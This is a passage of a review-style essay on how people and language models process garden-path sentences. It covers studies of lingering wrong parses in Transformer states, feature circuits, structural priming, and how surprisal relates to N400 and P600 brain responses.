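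High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's garden-path scores by 29 to 55 points and o3's by 2 to 21 points. Reasoning often lowered smaller models' scores. The smallest Qwen model lost 28 to 51 points on the four garden-path structures.

Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the two groups of sentences are hard for different reasons. Double embedding and similar nouns strain working memory, because the reader must keep several nouns apart until their verbs arrive. Models have far more working memory than people, so these sentences cause them little trouble. A garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation, and extra memory does not help with that. The researchers present this explanation as a conjecture that still needs testing.

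People with a larger working memory recovered better from garden paths in the 2006 study, so the human evidence does not separate memory from discarding a wrong parse so neatly. The control sentences are a more serious problem, because GPT-5 averaged 64.5 per cent on the controls for the four garden paths and 96.3 per cent on the controls for the other structures. That is a gap of 32 points on sentences with none of these difficulties, and the corresponding gap for the difficult sentences is 47 points. About two thirds of GPT-5's apparent weakness on garden paths therefore has nothing to do with discarding a wrong parse, and the questions themselves are a more likely cause.

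### Is "yes" a wrong answer?

In their first study, Amouyal and colleagues scored "no" as the correct answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?", as earlier researchers had done, though they acknowledged that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily". But after "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no garden path, people answered "no" only 19.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent after the garden path. GPT-5 answered "no" slightly less often after the reordered sentences (27 per cent) than after the garden paths (32 per cent). Most of these "yes" answers would have occurred without any mistake in parsing.

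Reasoning raised GPT-5's score on these garden paths from 32 to 87 per cent. Little of this gain can come from repairing parses, since the model had done no better on the reordered sentences at low effort. At high effort, it may have applied a stricter rule, answering "no" whenever the sentence did not say that the man hunted the deer. The gains on the MV/RR and NP/VP sentences are better evidence of recovery. GPT-5 scored about 35 points lower on those garden paths than on their controls at low effort, and high effort brought it close to the control scores.

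The NP/S question is also open to dispute because someone who saw that the lights were off has, in an ordinary sense, seen the lights. Other sentences in the set avoid this problem, such as "The president declared war was not an option", where the president clearly did not declare war. GPT-5 scored only 53 per cent even on the NP/S controls, which include "that" after the verb, so the wording of some questions probably lowered its score more than the ambiguity did.

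There is still evidence that misinterpretations linger. The comma cut people's errors by at least half in the last experiment by Christianson and colleagues, and the order of the clauses had a clear effect with verbs like "wash", where answering "yes" contradicts the sentence. Some models also show a large effect with verbs like "hunt". OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 18 per cent on the garden paths and 63 per cent on the reordered versions. The difference between a garden path and its control is therefore more informative than the score on the garden path alone.

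The human scores have another weakness. People scored 36.9 per cent on sentences like the one about the banker and the barber, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. A general tendency to say "yes" would lower the score wherever the correct answer is "no", and would help explain the 95.4 per cent on the simple questions in the first study, where the correct answer was "yes". The experimenters also marked answers that took more than five seconds as wrong. These factors affect difficult sentences and controls alike, so they distort the comparison between people and models more than the comparison between two versions of a sentence.

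The conditions also favoured the models. Each word disappeared after less than half a second, so people could not go back to "hunted" when they reached "ran". The models could use the whole sentence while answering, along with several worked examples. A fairer comparison would let people reread the sentence at their own pace, particularly if the model is allowed to reason at length. People would probably do better, though Christianson and colleagues found that they still misinterpret such sentences even then.

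These scores are for models available by autumn 2025. Amouyal and colleagues did not test Anthropic's or Google's closed models. GPT-5's gains from reasoning suggest that scores at low reasoning effort are a poor guide to what newer models can do. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) covers open models with up to 70 billion parameters, but none released in 2026.

As a control, Ding added a comma to each garden-path sentence and kept the words in the same order. The models answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" much more often after the garden path than after the comma version, and more often when the ambiguous phrase was long. Inference alone should not produce either difference. Ding also measured how strongly each garden path led a model to expect an object after the verb in a later sentence, a sign that the abandoned parse still had an effect. In the ten models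 that answered the control questions correctly, the sentences that produced the most "yes" answers did not tend to have the strongest effect on later text. An abandoned parse can therefore influence what a model writes next even when the model answers the question correctly.

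## What happens to the wrong analysis inside a language model?

An abandoned parse can keep affecting what a language model writes because the model has no way to erase it. GPT-2, Llama and most other current language models are left-to-right Transformers. Such a model computes a state for each word at each layer, using only that word and the words before it. A mechanism called attention gives each word access to the states of all earlier words. When the model reaches "ran" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", it can use the state of "deer" but cannot change it.

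### What fixed states allow

A left-to-right Transformer computes the same state for "deer" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" as in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer is the object of "hunted", because the two sentences are identical up to that word. Some theories of human parsing hold that readers repair a wrong tree by moving "the deer" from one clause to the other. The Transformer cannot change states it has already computed, or go back and reread "deer" after seeing "ran", as a person can. But the states it computes from "ran" onwards can reflect the correct parse. The model can use the old states, the new ones or both when processing later text, and Ding points out that the architecture alone does not determine which.

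Bidirectional models can revise their states for earlier words if they reprocess the sentence after every new word. Madureira and colleagues measured how much BERT does this in sentences such as "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention". When BERT had read only "The professor noticed the grant", its state for "noticed" was further from its final value than in the control sentence with "that". Once BERT had read one word past "gained", the difference had almost disappeared. The disambiguation changed the state of the ambiguous verb about three times as much as a word in a similar position changes earlier states in an ordinary sentence.

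A left-to-right model can get something like a second reading if the text appears twice. Madureira and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Springer and colleagues to repeat the input, so that the model has the whole first copy available when it processes "deer" in the second. A model that copies out a sentence while reasoning about it can also use the earlier copy this way, which may partly explain why reasoning helped GPT-5 with some garden paths.

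The overall parse can also change while earlier states stay fixed. Eisape and colleagues showed how this can happen in "Even though the band left the party went on". Like Li and colleagues, they extracted trees from the distances between GPT-2's states. Before "went", the tree linked "party" to "left" as its object. The states for "left" and "party" did not change when GPT-2 read "went", but the new state for "went" was closer to "party" than "left" was, so the tree linked "party" to "went" instead.

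Researchers can sometimes decode a parse from a model's states without the model using that parse. Eisape and colleagues built three tools to decode partial parses from GPT-2's states, then used each to edit the states in favour of one parse. With one tool, the edits changed GPT-2's predictions as intended. At the most responsive layer, they made continuations that fitted the correct NP/Z parse about eight times as probable. The other two tools could also decode parses, but edits made with them did not have the expected effect.

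### Signs of more than one reading

Early work on GPT-2 compared whole states without trying to interpret them. *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2* (Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff, 2022) compared a word's state in a garden-path sentence with its state in the control sentence by adding up the differences between their numbers. The total rose just before the disambiguating word, as the model began to expect different continuations. It also rose at "cave" in "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape". If the sentence had begun "The captive who was walked into the dark cave", the next word "lit" could have been the main verb, as in "lit the torches". Surprisal did not reveal this ambiguity. But the total shows only that two states differ, not what the difference represents or whether it affects the model's predictions.

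Sampling many completions of a sentence is another way to estimate how much weight a model gives each reading. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) generated 100 completions for each of 20 NP/S and 20 NP/Z beginnings. After NP/S beginnings such as "The employees understood the contract", 27 per cent of GPT-2's completions made the last noun the subject of an embedded clause, and nearly all the rest made it an object. After NP/Z beginnings such as "Even though the band left the party", only 3 per cent followed the correct parse. GPT-2 thus gave substantial weight to both readings in the NP/S sentences, but nearly all its weight to one reading in the NP/Z sentences.

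When they then added the disambiguating word, GPT-2 usually treated the noun as a subject, but about a quarter of its NP/Z completions mixed the two structures. In "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned", for example, the main clause should have started at "the tango", but GPT-2 added another one after the comma, as if "the tango began" still belonged to the clause about dancing. Such completions were very rare when the beginning contained a comma after "danced". So GPT-2 could treat "the tango" as a subject without treating it as the start of the main clause.

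### Looking for the features behind a preference

Completions show what a model prefers but not how it computes that preference. A network's individual units, its neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in BERT, for example, responds to the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state at each word as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

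Hanna and Mueller applied this method to Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). In beginnings such as "After the politician signed the bill", they looked for features that affected the model's preference between a comma, which fits the wrong parse, and "was", which fits the correct one. They estimated each feature's effect, because there were too many features to set each one to zero and run the model again. The estimate is the feature's activity multiplied by the average slope of the model's preference with respect to that activity, taken over ten points between zero and the actual activity. The features with the largest effects, and the links between them, form a feature circuit.

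Hanna and Mueller labelled by hand all the features in the Pythia circuits, 65 for NP/Z sentences and 155 for NP/S sentences. Most were in the early layers and detected single words. One responded only to "the" and shifted the model's preference between parses, although that word should not favour either. Features in the later layers were more syntactic. Some detected subjects, some objects and some places where a subordinate clause could end. A few had no clear meaning.

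In both constructions, more than half the features favouring each reading were active at once on the ambiguous beginnings. A separate tool, like the one Eisape and colleagues developed, also gave moderate probabilities to both parses at every layer except the last, where it worked poorly.

Hanna and Mueller then tested whether the syntactic features had the effects their labels implied. In the NP/Z sentences, they turned subject detectors on and object detectors off at "bill", and activated the clause-end detectors at "signed" instead of "bill". Pythia's preference switched from the comma to "was". The opposite change in the NP/S sentences shifted it towards the wrong parse, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. They repeated the test with what they describe as 7,952 NP/Z sentences from the SAP Benchmark. But the benchmark has only 24 NP/Z items and about 8,000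 readings of them, so most of the 7,952 sentences were probably duplicates.

### Do the same features answer questions?

If a model repaired its first parse, features such as the object detector at "the deer" should help determine its answer to a later question about the sentence. Hanna and Mueller could test this only in Gemma, because Pythia gave the same answer to every question. Gemma answered 83 per cent of the NP/S questions and 71 per cent of the NP/Z questions correctly.

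They built a new circuit for answering the questions and compared it with the one for parsing. The two circuits shared no features for NP/S sentences, and the overlap was 0.2 per cent for NP/Z sentences. Changing the parsing features also had little effect on Gemma's answers. The features with the most influence on the answers had little to do with syntax. Some promoted "Yes" and were also active on phrases such as "Of course".

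Hanna and Mueller concluded that Gemma did not repair its parse to answer the question. It also did not seem to build a new parse, as a person would in reanalysis. This could help explain why a model's answers about a garden-path sentence can be unreliable evidence of how it parsed the sentence.

How far this conclusion goes depends on how complete the circuits are. Faithfulness measures this by comparing the circuit's preference for one continuation with the full model's:

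faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no features) / (preference in the full model − preference with no features)

A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's preference. Pythia's NP/S circuit scored 0.20, so it accounts for only a fifth of the preference. Its NP/Z circuit scored 3.48, which exaggerates the preference, probably because the circuit lacks many features that favour the wrong parse. Gemma's circuits scored 0.07 and 0.23. A score near 1 would have required many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

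These scores don't undermine the findings that features for both readings can be active at once and that changing them can flip a preference, since neither finding requires a complete list of features. But nobody can tell from a partial list how much of the model's parsing depends on crude word detectors. The conclusion about questions is the least secure because it rests on Gemma's circuits. A parsing circuit that accounts for 7 or 23 per cent of a preference could easily omit the features that question answering reuses.

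The choice of features can also affect which parse researchers find. *Priors in Time* (2025) examined Gemma-2-2B on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb meaning "to operate". Grouping the words by their sparse autoencoder features gave the misleading parse, in which "the old man" is a phrase. The paper also split each internal state into a part predictable from the earlier words and a part that was new, and grouping the words by the predictable part gave the correct parse. For these sentences, the paper compared only similarities between words, so the result does not show which grouping, if either, Gemma uses.

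### Priming by an abandoned parse

Another way to detect a leftover parse is through structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just met. Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues used it in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (2006). One sentence that participants read began "While the man was visiting the children", but the children turned out to be the subject of "played outside". After each such sentence, participants completed a new fragment, such as "While the nurse washed".

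Ding reports that in the first of Van Gompel and colleagues' three experiments, people gave the new verb an object in 33.6 per cent of completions after a garden-path sentence and 29.1 per cent after the same sentence with a comma. When the garden-path sentence is parsed correctly, "visiting" has no object, so the object structure that people reused must have come from the parse they had abandoned. Van Gompel and colleagues left open whether that structure persisted as a memory or because readers had not fully reanalysed the sentence.

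Ding gave language models the same kind of task, and the raw comparison often showed the opposite effect. Only four of the twelve models reliably wrote more objects after the garden-path sentence, and seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models wrote significantly fewer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the share of completions with an object was 17.6 percentage points lower after the garden-path sentence.

The missing comma caused the reversal. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29 per cent of a model's completions were also garden paths without a comma, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". After a sentence with a comma, at most 2.4 per cent were. The baby is not the object of "washed", so such a completion counts against priming by the wrong parse, although the model is copying the unusual style of the earlier sentence. The human participants spoke their completions, so they could not leave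 out a comma.

With these completions excluded, all twelve models wrote more objects after the garden-path sentence, by a median of 10 percentage points. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, because removing completions without objects mainly from the garden-path condition raises the share with objects there. A fairer comparison controls the punctuation of the earlier sentence.

### Separating the parse from the comma and the verb

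Ding used several versions of each sentence:

| Version | Example | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | The verb, without the wrong parse |
| No possible object | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | The missing comma |
| No possible object, comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | The effect of a comma by itself |
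| Real object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | The full effect of an object |
| Pronoun | While the man hunted they ran into the woods. | A habit of leaving out commas after such verbs |
| Passive | While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods. | The words "hunted the deer" |

After each version came a new beginning that shared no content words with it. Ding measured how strongly the model preferred "While the nurse washed the baby," to "While the nurse washed, the baby". These contain the same words, but the baby is an object only when the comma comes at the end. The effect of the abandoned parse is then a difference between two differences:

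effect = (garden path − "slept" without a comma) − (comma version − "slept" with a comma)

The sentences within each pair of brackets have the same punctuation, and each verb occurs once with a comma and once without. This leaves the part of the effect that appears only when the comma is missing and the verb allows an object, which is when the model builds the wrong parse.

Ding ran this test on 22 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. All 22 were more likely to make "the baby" an object after the garden-path sentence than expected from the controls, and in 21 the effect was reliable. It averaged 1.04 bits, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. This was 76 per cent of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really was the object. With 48 new sets of sentences, the effect appeared again in all 22 models but was about half as large. When twelve models wrote their own completions,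 the share with an object rose by an average of 5 percentage points under the same controls.

The pronoun version tests whether the models had only learned that this writer omits commas. "They" cannot be an object, so the pronoun version does not invite the same wrong analysis. If punctuation were the whole explanation, the garden path should have no more effect than the pronoun version. The garden path had a larger effect in every model, and the difference was about two thirds of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore requires a noun phrase that could be an object.

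The passive version contains the words "hunted the deer", but the deer cannot be the object because the man is being hunted. The passive version's effect was typically only 12 per cent of the garden path's, but it was 45 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. The familiar combination of words can therefore have a substantial effect of its own in some of the strongest models.

### Where the old parse survives

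To find out which states caused the effect, Ding used activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's states with states from another text and observing how its output changes. Ding replaced the states of "the deer" in the garden-path sentence with those from the comma version, where the model already treats the deer as a subject. In another test, Ding kept the original states of "the deer" and instead replaced those of the main clause, "ran into the woods".

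Across nine models, an average of 37 per cent of the effect remained after Ding replaced the states of "the deer". In the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, about 1 per cent remained, with a margin of error that reaches about 22 per cent. Replacing the states of the main clause left the average effect intact. The abandoned parse therefore affects how the models process later text mainly through the states they computed before "ran" contradicted it.

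Swapping in states from another text might disrupt the model regardless of what they encoded. To check this, Ding took new states for "the deer" from the same garden-path sentence, preceded by "It was a quiet morning." These states still encoded the deer as an object, and between 70 and 111 per cent of the effect remained. In two of the three models tested, replacing the states only in the upper half of the layers made no difference, which suggests that the models use the states in the lower and middle layers when processing later text.

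The architecture did not guarantee this result. Fixed states keep information about the old parse available, but the model could have used only the main clause, which is more recent and fits the correct parse.

Information can also persist after a text corrects it. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight models, the earlier day still influenced later predictions more than it did when the text gave it as the day of a different event. In six models, however, this influence passed through the words after the original statement instead of coming directly from it.

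### Adapting to the correct parse

The garden-path sentence also has an opposite effect when the model processes another garden path. In "While the nurse washed the baby cried", the word "cried" is more surprising if the model expects "the baby" to be the object of "washed". The abandoned parse from the earlier sentence should therefore raise the surprisal of "cried", but on average it hardly did. In four models, surprisal was reliably lower than the controls predicted.

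Ding explains this as an adaptation. When "ran" turns out to be the right continuation after "the deer", the model then gives that structure a higher probability, and the increase is larger if "ran" was more surprising. The differences between sentences fit this account. The earlier sentence raised the surprisal of words like "cried" more when a model had given a higher probability to an object after the verb. In 21 of the 22 models, it raised their surprisal less when the disambiguating word had been more surprising.

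Because sentences that differ in surprisal may also differ in other ways, Ding kept everything up to "the deer" the same and changed only the ending, so that the model built the same wrong parse each time. More surprising endings produced more adaptation in the three models that had shown this pattern most clearly, but had no such effect in two that had not. Patching also separated the two influences, since replacing the states of "the deer" made "cried" less surprising and replacing those of the main clause made it more surprising.

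Some parts of this account are less secure. Ding wrote down the predictions before collecting most of the data, but devised the main comparison after inspecting results from two models. With new sentences, only 6 of 15 models showed a link between the expectation of an object and later surprisal. Ding also tried to strengthen the wrong parse by adding context, for instance that the man had been tracking the deer since dawn. This did not reliably strengthen the expectation of an object, so the evidence that the wrong parse causes the effect comes mainly from patching.

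### Serial or parallel?

These experiments suggest that a left-to-right Transformer can represent more than one reading at a time. Pythia and Gemma had active features for both readings, and GPT-2 could continue the same NP/S beginning either way. One reading can far outweigh the other, however. GPT-2 gave the correct NP/Z parse a weight of only 3 per cent. In Ding's study, the abandoned parse also had a larger effect when the model predicted an object more strongly, which fits a gradual preference better than an all-or-nothing choice.

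It is less clear whether the models hold two complete parses. A subject detector and an object detector might both be active at "the deer" because the model has two competing trees, or because it has one undecided representation of the noun. Hanna and Mueller also distinguish representing two readings from recognising that they exclude each other, and they did not establish that the models recognise this. GPT-2's sentence about the tango suggests that GPT-2 does not always do so.

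The survival of the old parse also does not show whether the model held one reading or several. A model that represented only one reading would leave the same kind of unchanged state as a model that gave that reading more weight than others. A parallel model also would not explain why people slow down more than language models predict, since Timkey and colleagues found that limiting the number of parses did not close that gap.

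The comparable question for people is whether they keep the old and new parses separately. Slattery and colleagues had proposed that readers build the correct parse without erasing the wrong one, and Ding's models do something similar, with the two parses in the states of different words. Ding suggests testing people with garden paths that are identical up to "the deer" but have more or less surprising endings. If only the leftover parse matters, the ending should not affect how people read the next garden path. If readers also learn from their mistakes, a more surprising ending should make the next garden path easier to read.

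## How do brains and language models respond to a word that makes no sense?

"He spread the warm bread with socks" makes no sense however it is parsed, and a reader's brain responds to "socks" within half a second. EEG recordings show this response, and they usually show a different one when a word breaks the grammar. EEG is therefore a harder test for language models than reading times are, because a successful theory has to predict which response a word will produce as well as how large it will be.

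### The N400 and the P600

Surprising events of many kinds produce a positive wave in the EEG, the P300, some 300 to 600 milliseconds later. Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, found that senseless words produce a negative wave instead. Participants read 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second. For two groups, a quarter of the sentences ended in a word that didn't fit. Eleven people read moderately odd endings, such as "He took a sip from the waterfall", and twelve read strongly odd ones, such as "He took a sip from the transmitter". Both kinds produced a negative wave that peaked about 400 milliseconds after the last word appeared, and the stronger anomalies produced a larger wave. A third group of nine read only sensible sentences, some of which ended in oversized letters, and these words produced a positive wave even though they were also unexpected.

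Kutas and Hillyard suggested that the N400 might reflect a "second look" at the word, and left open whether it was specific to meaning. Later experiments showed that every word produces an N400, so researchers measure the difference from a control sentence, called the N400 effect. *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which the N400 shrank as a word's cloze probability rose, with correlations of 0.9 or more in magnitude. The size of the N400 depends on how strongly the context supports the word that appears. In "The bill was due at the end of the hour", most people expect "month", but "hour" produces about the same N400 as an equally unlikely word in a sentence with no obvious ending.

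In 1992, Lee Osterhout and Phillip Holcomb reported the P600, a late positive wave in readers' brain activity. In one of their garden-path sentences, "The broker persuaded to sell the stock was sent to jail", readers take "persuaded" as the main verb until "to" rules that out, and "to" produced the wave. When "hoped" replaced "persuaded", the sentence had no grammatical parse, and "was" produced a similar wave. Other researchers found the P600 after agreement errors, such as the Dutch for "The spoilt child throw", and in NP/S garden paths.

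*Brain potentials elicited by prose-embedded linguistic anomalies* illustrates the division with two sentences. "The cat will bake the food" produces an N400, and "The cat will eating the food" a P600. The two responses differ in timing and polarity, whereas a single process might be expected to produce responses that differ only in size. Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain processes meaning and syntax separately, as modular theories of parsing hold. A 1998 experiment, which Li and Futrell (2024) describe in *Decomposition of surprisal*, supported this view by finding that words that broke both the meaning and the grammar produced both waves.

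Some researchers argued that the P600 was a late P300, the brain's general response to rare and informative events, rather than a response specific to syntax. Grammatical errors are rare in print, so the early experiments could not easily rule this out.

### "The hearty meal was devouring the kids"

This sentence is grammatical but makes no sense, because meals do not devour anything. On the simple division, "devouring" should therefore produce an N400. Kim and Osterhout (2005), in *The independence of combinatory semantic processing*, recorded 24 students reading such sentences and found a P600 from about 550 milliseconds, with no reliable N400 effect. Gina Kuperberg and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2003 for "For breakfast the eggs would only eat", and Herman Kolk and colleagues for the Dutch equivalent of "The fox that hunted the poachers". In all of these role reversals,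 the words suggest a plausible event, but the grammar assigns the wrong roles in it.

Kim and Osterhout proposed that readers had combined "meal" and "devour" in the plausible way, with the meal as the thing eaten, so that "devouring" looked like a grammatical mistake for "devoured". They also considered that an inanimate subject might lead readers to expect a passive verb, or that readers might notice the implausible meaning and begin a repair so quickly that no N400 had time to develop.

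A second experiment, with 29 new participants, used sentences like "The dusty tabletops were devouring". Tabletops, like meals, are inanimate and can't devour anything, so both alternative explanations predict another P600. But people don't devour tabletops either, so the words don't suggest a plausible event. These sentences produced an N400 and no P600.

The contrast is not always so clear. *Getting real about Semantic Illusions* (Brouwer, Fitz and Hoeks, 2012) cites a 2009 study in which the tabletop sentences produced both waves. Kuperberg's group also found a P600 without a reliable N400 for "For breakfast the eggs would watch", although eggs are no more likely to be watched than to watch. Kuperberg and colleagues (2005) found an N400 and no P600 when the subject could perform the action and the verb was merely unlikely. The waves overlap in time and have opposite polarity, so a strong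 P600 can hide part of an N400, which complicates the interpretation of all these results.

### Three explanations of the reversed response

One family of theories adds a separate plausibility route. While one process works out the roles from the grammar, another uses word meanings and general knowledge to guess the most likely event. In a role reversal, the guess causes no difficulty, so there is no N400 effect, but it conflicts with the grammatical analysis, and this conflict produces the P600. Sikos, Duffield and Kim (2016) found behavioural support for such a guess when they asked people to continue sentence beginnings quickly with either "by" or "the". People chose "by", which suits a passive, more often after "The hearty meal was devouring" than after "The sealed envelope was devouring". Most still chose "the", so plausibility influences people's readings but doesn't always override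 the grammar.

Brouwer and colleagues reviewed five theories of this kind and found that none explained all the evidence. In one experiment, people read a story about a tourist and a suitcase, which continued "Next, the woman told the suitcase". The word "suitcase" produced a P600 but no N400. It is hard to see what plausible event the extra route in these theories could have found, since people don't talk to suitcases.

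A single-route theory holds that the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and the P600 the effort of integrating that meaning into an interpretation of the whole sentence. "Meal" makes "devour" easier to retrieve even when the meal is doing the eating, and a story about a suitcase makes "suitcase" easier to retrieve. Integration then fails in both cases. In Dutch, the equivalent of "The javelin has the athletes thrown" produces only a P600, because javelins and athletes bring throwing to mind. If the last word is "summarized" instead, the earlier words don't make it easier to retrieve, and both waves appear.

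Negated sentences provide independent evidence that the N400 reflects how easily a word is retrieved. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) found that "bird" produced an equally small N400 in "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird". The second statement is false, but "robin" makes "bird" easy to retrieve in both. A P600 can occur without any anomaly. In another experiment, readers showed a P600 to "These artists are gifted" when a speaker said it ironically about an orchestra that was playing badly.

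Brouwer and colleagues compare their theory's predictions with those of the five rival theories, and theirs does best. However, they already knew most of those results when they designed it. Their theory also predicts an N400 for "For breakfast the eggs would watch", but the original study found no reliable one. They point out that some of that study's control sentences contained verbs that were just as hard to retrieve. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after the result was known.

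A third explanation is that readers correct what they take to be errors. Edward Gibson and colleagues (2013) argued that people allow for slips by writers and misreadings of their own. A sensible reader then weighs each sentence the writer might have intended by Bayes' rule:

P(intended | read) ∝ P(intended) × P(read | intended)

On the noisy-channel account, readers favour interpretations that are plausible and that a small slip could have turned into the sentence they see. People often understand "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if it contained "to the daughter", because writers do drop short words. Similarly, readers correct "The hearty meal was devouring" to "The hearty meal was devoured", and the correction produces the P600. No small change makes "The dusty tabletops were devouring" plausible, since tabletops aren't devoured either.

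Rachel Ryskin and colleagues (2021) changed the last word of "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing anecdote". "Hearse", which resembles no suitable word, produced an N400. "Anecdotes", a grammatical error with an obvious correction, produced a P600. "Antidote", which is wrong in meaning but looks like a slip for "anecdote", produced a smaller N400 than "hearse" and also a P600, though a weaker one than "anecdotes".

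Retrieval and integration alone do not obviously predict that a spelling resemblance will matter so much. But the suitcase sentence and ironic remarks are awkward cases for error correction, because they contain no likely slip. Garden paths are awkward for it too. The sentence about the broker has nothing to correct, although readers may suspect a mistake before they find the right parse.

### How well surprisal predicts the N400

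In studies published in 2013 and 2015, Stefan Frank and colleagues tested whether a word's surprisal predicted EEG responses in people reading ordinary English sentences. They calculated surprisal using grammars, recurrent networks, and models that predict each word from the previous few. Words with higher surprisal produced larger N400s, at least among content words such as nouns and verbs.

Michaelov and colleagues asked whether surprisal could replace the other explanations of the N400. Fifty people read 125 sentence beginnings, each of which had four possible endings, as in "It's hard to admit when one is":

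- "wrong", the commonest answer in a cloze task;
- "incorrect", a rare answer with a similar meaning;
- "lonely", an equally rare but plausible answer with an unrelated meaning;
- "screened", an implausible word that nobody had given.

GPT-3's surprisal predicted the N400 better than cloze probability, people's plausibility ratings, or two measures of how similar the last word was in meaning to the earlier ones. Once surprisal was in the regression model, adding plausibility or similarity did not reliably improve the prediction. Cloze probability did much worse, presumably because it is unreliable for unlikely words.

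GPT-3 predicted the N400 least accurately for words like "incorrect", which are close in meaning to the best ending. These words produced an N400 almost as small as the best endings did, although only 2.3 per cent of people gave them in the cloze task, compared with 49.8 per cent for the best endings. GPT-3 rated them as more predictable than words like "lonely", but not by enough to account for their small N400. The brain may prepare for a meaning, and so for every word close to it, whereas a language model must divide its probability among individual words.

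Larger models and models trained on more text fit reading times worse but the N400 better. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) compared Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on nine N400 datasets and four reading-time datasets. The two trends diverged after about two billion tokens of training. By then the models had made most of their progress in simple next-word prediction, and further training mainly made their text more coherent. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading times depend more on surface statistics and the N400 more on meaning. If so, a model that predicts reading times poorly because it has been trained on too much text, or is too large, may still be a good guide to how well a word's meaning fits its context.

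### Why one number cannot predict two responses

Surprisal has been much less successful at predicting the P600. Frank and colleagues found no effect of surprisal on it. *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) reports the same split for a model that processes speech. The model's surprisal predicted the EEG response from 300 to 600 milliseconds, but not from 600 to 1,000. The eye-tracking results were similar, since surprisal roughly matched forward reading time but not rereading, though a P600 and a regression may not have the same cause.

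Ryskin's sentences show that surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, but not what kind of anomaly it creates. Both "hearse" and "anecdotes" are improbable after "an amusing", so both have high surprisal, but "hearse" produces an N400 and "anecdotes" produces a P600.

*Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*, which supports the retrieval and integration theory, suggests that Frank and colleagues found no effect on the P600 because their language models were barely sensitive to meaning. *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* (2021) describes a neural model that calculates how improbable each new interpretation is, given the previous one. This kind of surprisal tracks the P600, but it is a different quantity from the one GPT-2 produces. It is still an open question whether it predicts fine gradations in the size of the P600.

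Li and Futrell keep ordinary surprisal but divide it between the two waves. In their theory, a reader first forms a quick, shallow impression of the word, which may be wrong, and then moves to the word that is really there. The shallow impression gives each candidate word w a weight:

weight(w) ∝ P(w | context) × e^(−λ × d(w, x))

Here x is the word on the page, and d measures how much w differs from x in spelling and meaning. The setting λ controls how closely readers examine the word. At zero, they rely only on expectation, and at very high values they rely only on the actual word. Shallow surprisal is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what readers expected and their first impression of the word, and it predicts the N400. Deep surprisal is the rest of the word's surprisal, and it predicts the P600.

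Some invented numbers show how this works. Let "anecdote" have a probability of 1/2 in the storyteller sentence, and each of the wrong words a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits of surprisal. Suppose the first impression corrects "anecdotes" completely, corrects "antidote" with a weight of one half, and leaves "hearse" alone. For "antidote", the shallow part is then

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.5) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 × 1,024) = 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 bits

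| Last word | Total surprisal | Shallow part (N400) | Deep part (P600) | Response in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anecdote | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | Control |
| hearse | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 | N400 |
| antidote | 10 bits | 4.5 bits | 5.5 bits | Smaller N400 and a P600 |
| anecdotes | 10 bits | 1 bit | 9 bits | P600 |

Li and Futrell simulated seven EEG studies with probabilities from GPT-2 and analysed individual responses in three of them. Shallow surprisal predicted the N400 in all three, and deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two. GPT-2 surprisal that was not split into these two parts did not predict the P600 in any of the three.

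Li and Futrell's method made these results easier to reach. They chose λ separately for each experiment by looking at which value gave the right pattern, and the chosen values ranged from 0.6 to 2. They argue that the depth of reading does vary with the task and the context, but fixing λ in advance would test the theory much harder. They also had GPT-3 propose the candidate corrections, and its instructions included a sentence from one of the experiments they simulated, "The hearty meal was devouring", with the correction "devoured". However, they report similar results with other ways of generating candidates. None of the seven studies used garden-path sentences, so the theory has yet to be tested on some of the sentences that first revealed the P600.

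### Role reversal and negation in language models

A model can predict the brain's response to an anomalous word only if it gives that word a lower probability than a sensible one. In *What BERT Is Not* (2020), Allyson Ettinger tested BERT on sentences from earlier N400 experiments. Some were role reversals, such as "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served". BERT generally gave "served" a higher probability when the waitress did the serving, but the difference was smaller than in people's cloze answers. On the simple negation items from Fischler and colleagues, BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence but in none of the negative ones. For example, "bird" got the higher probability after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a".

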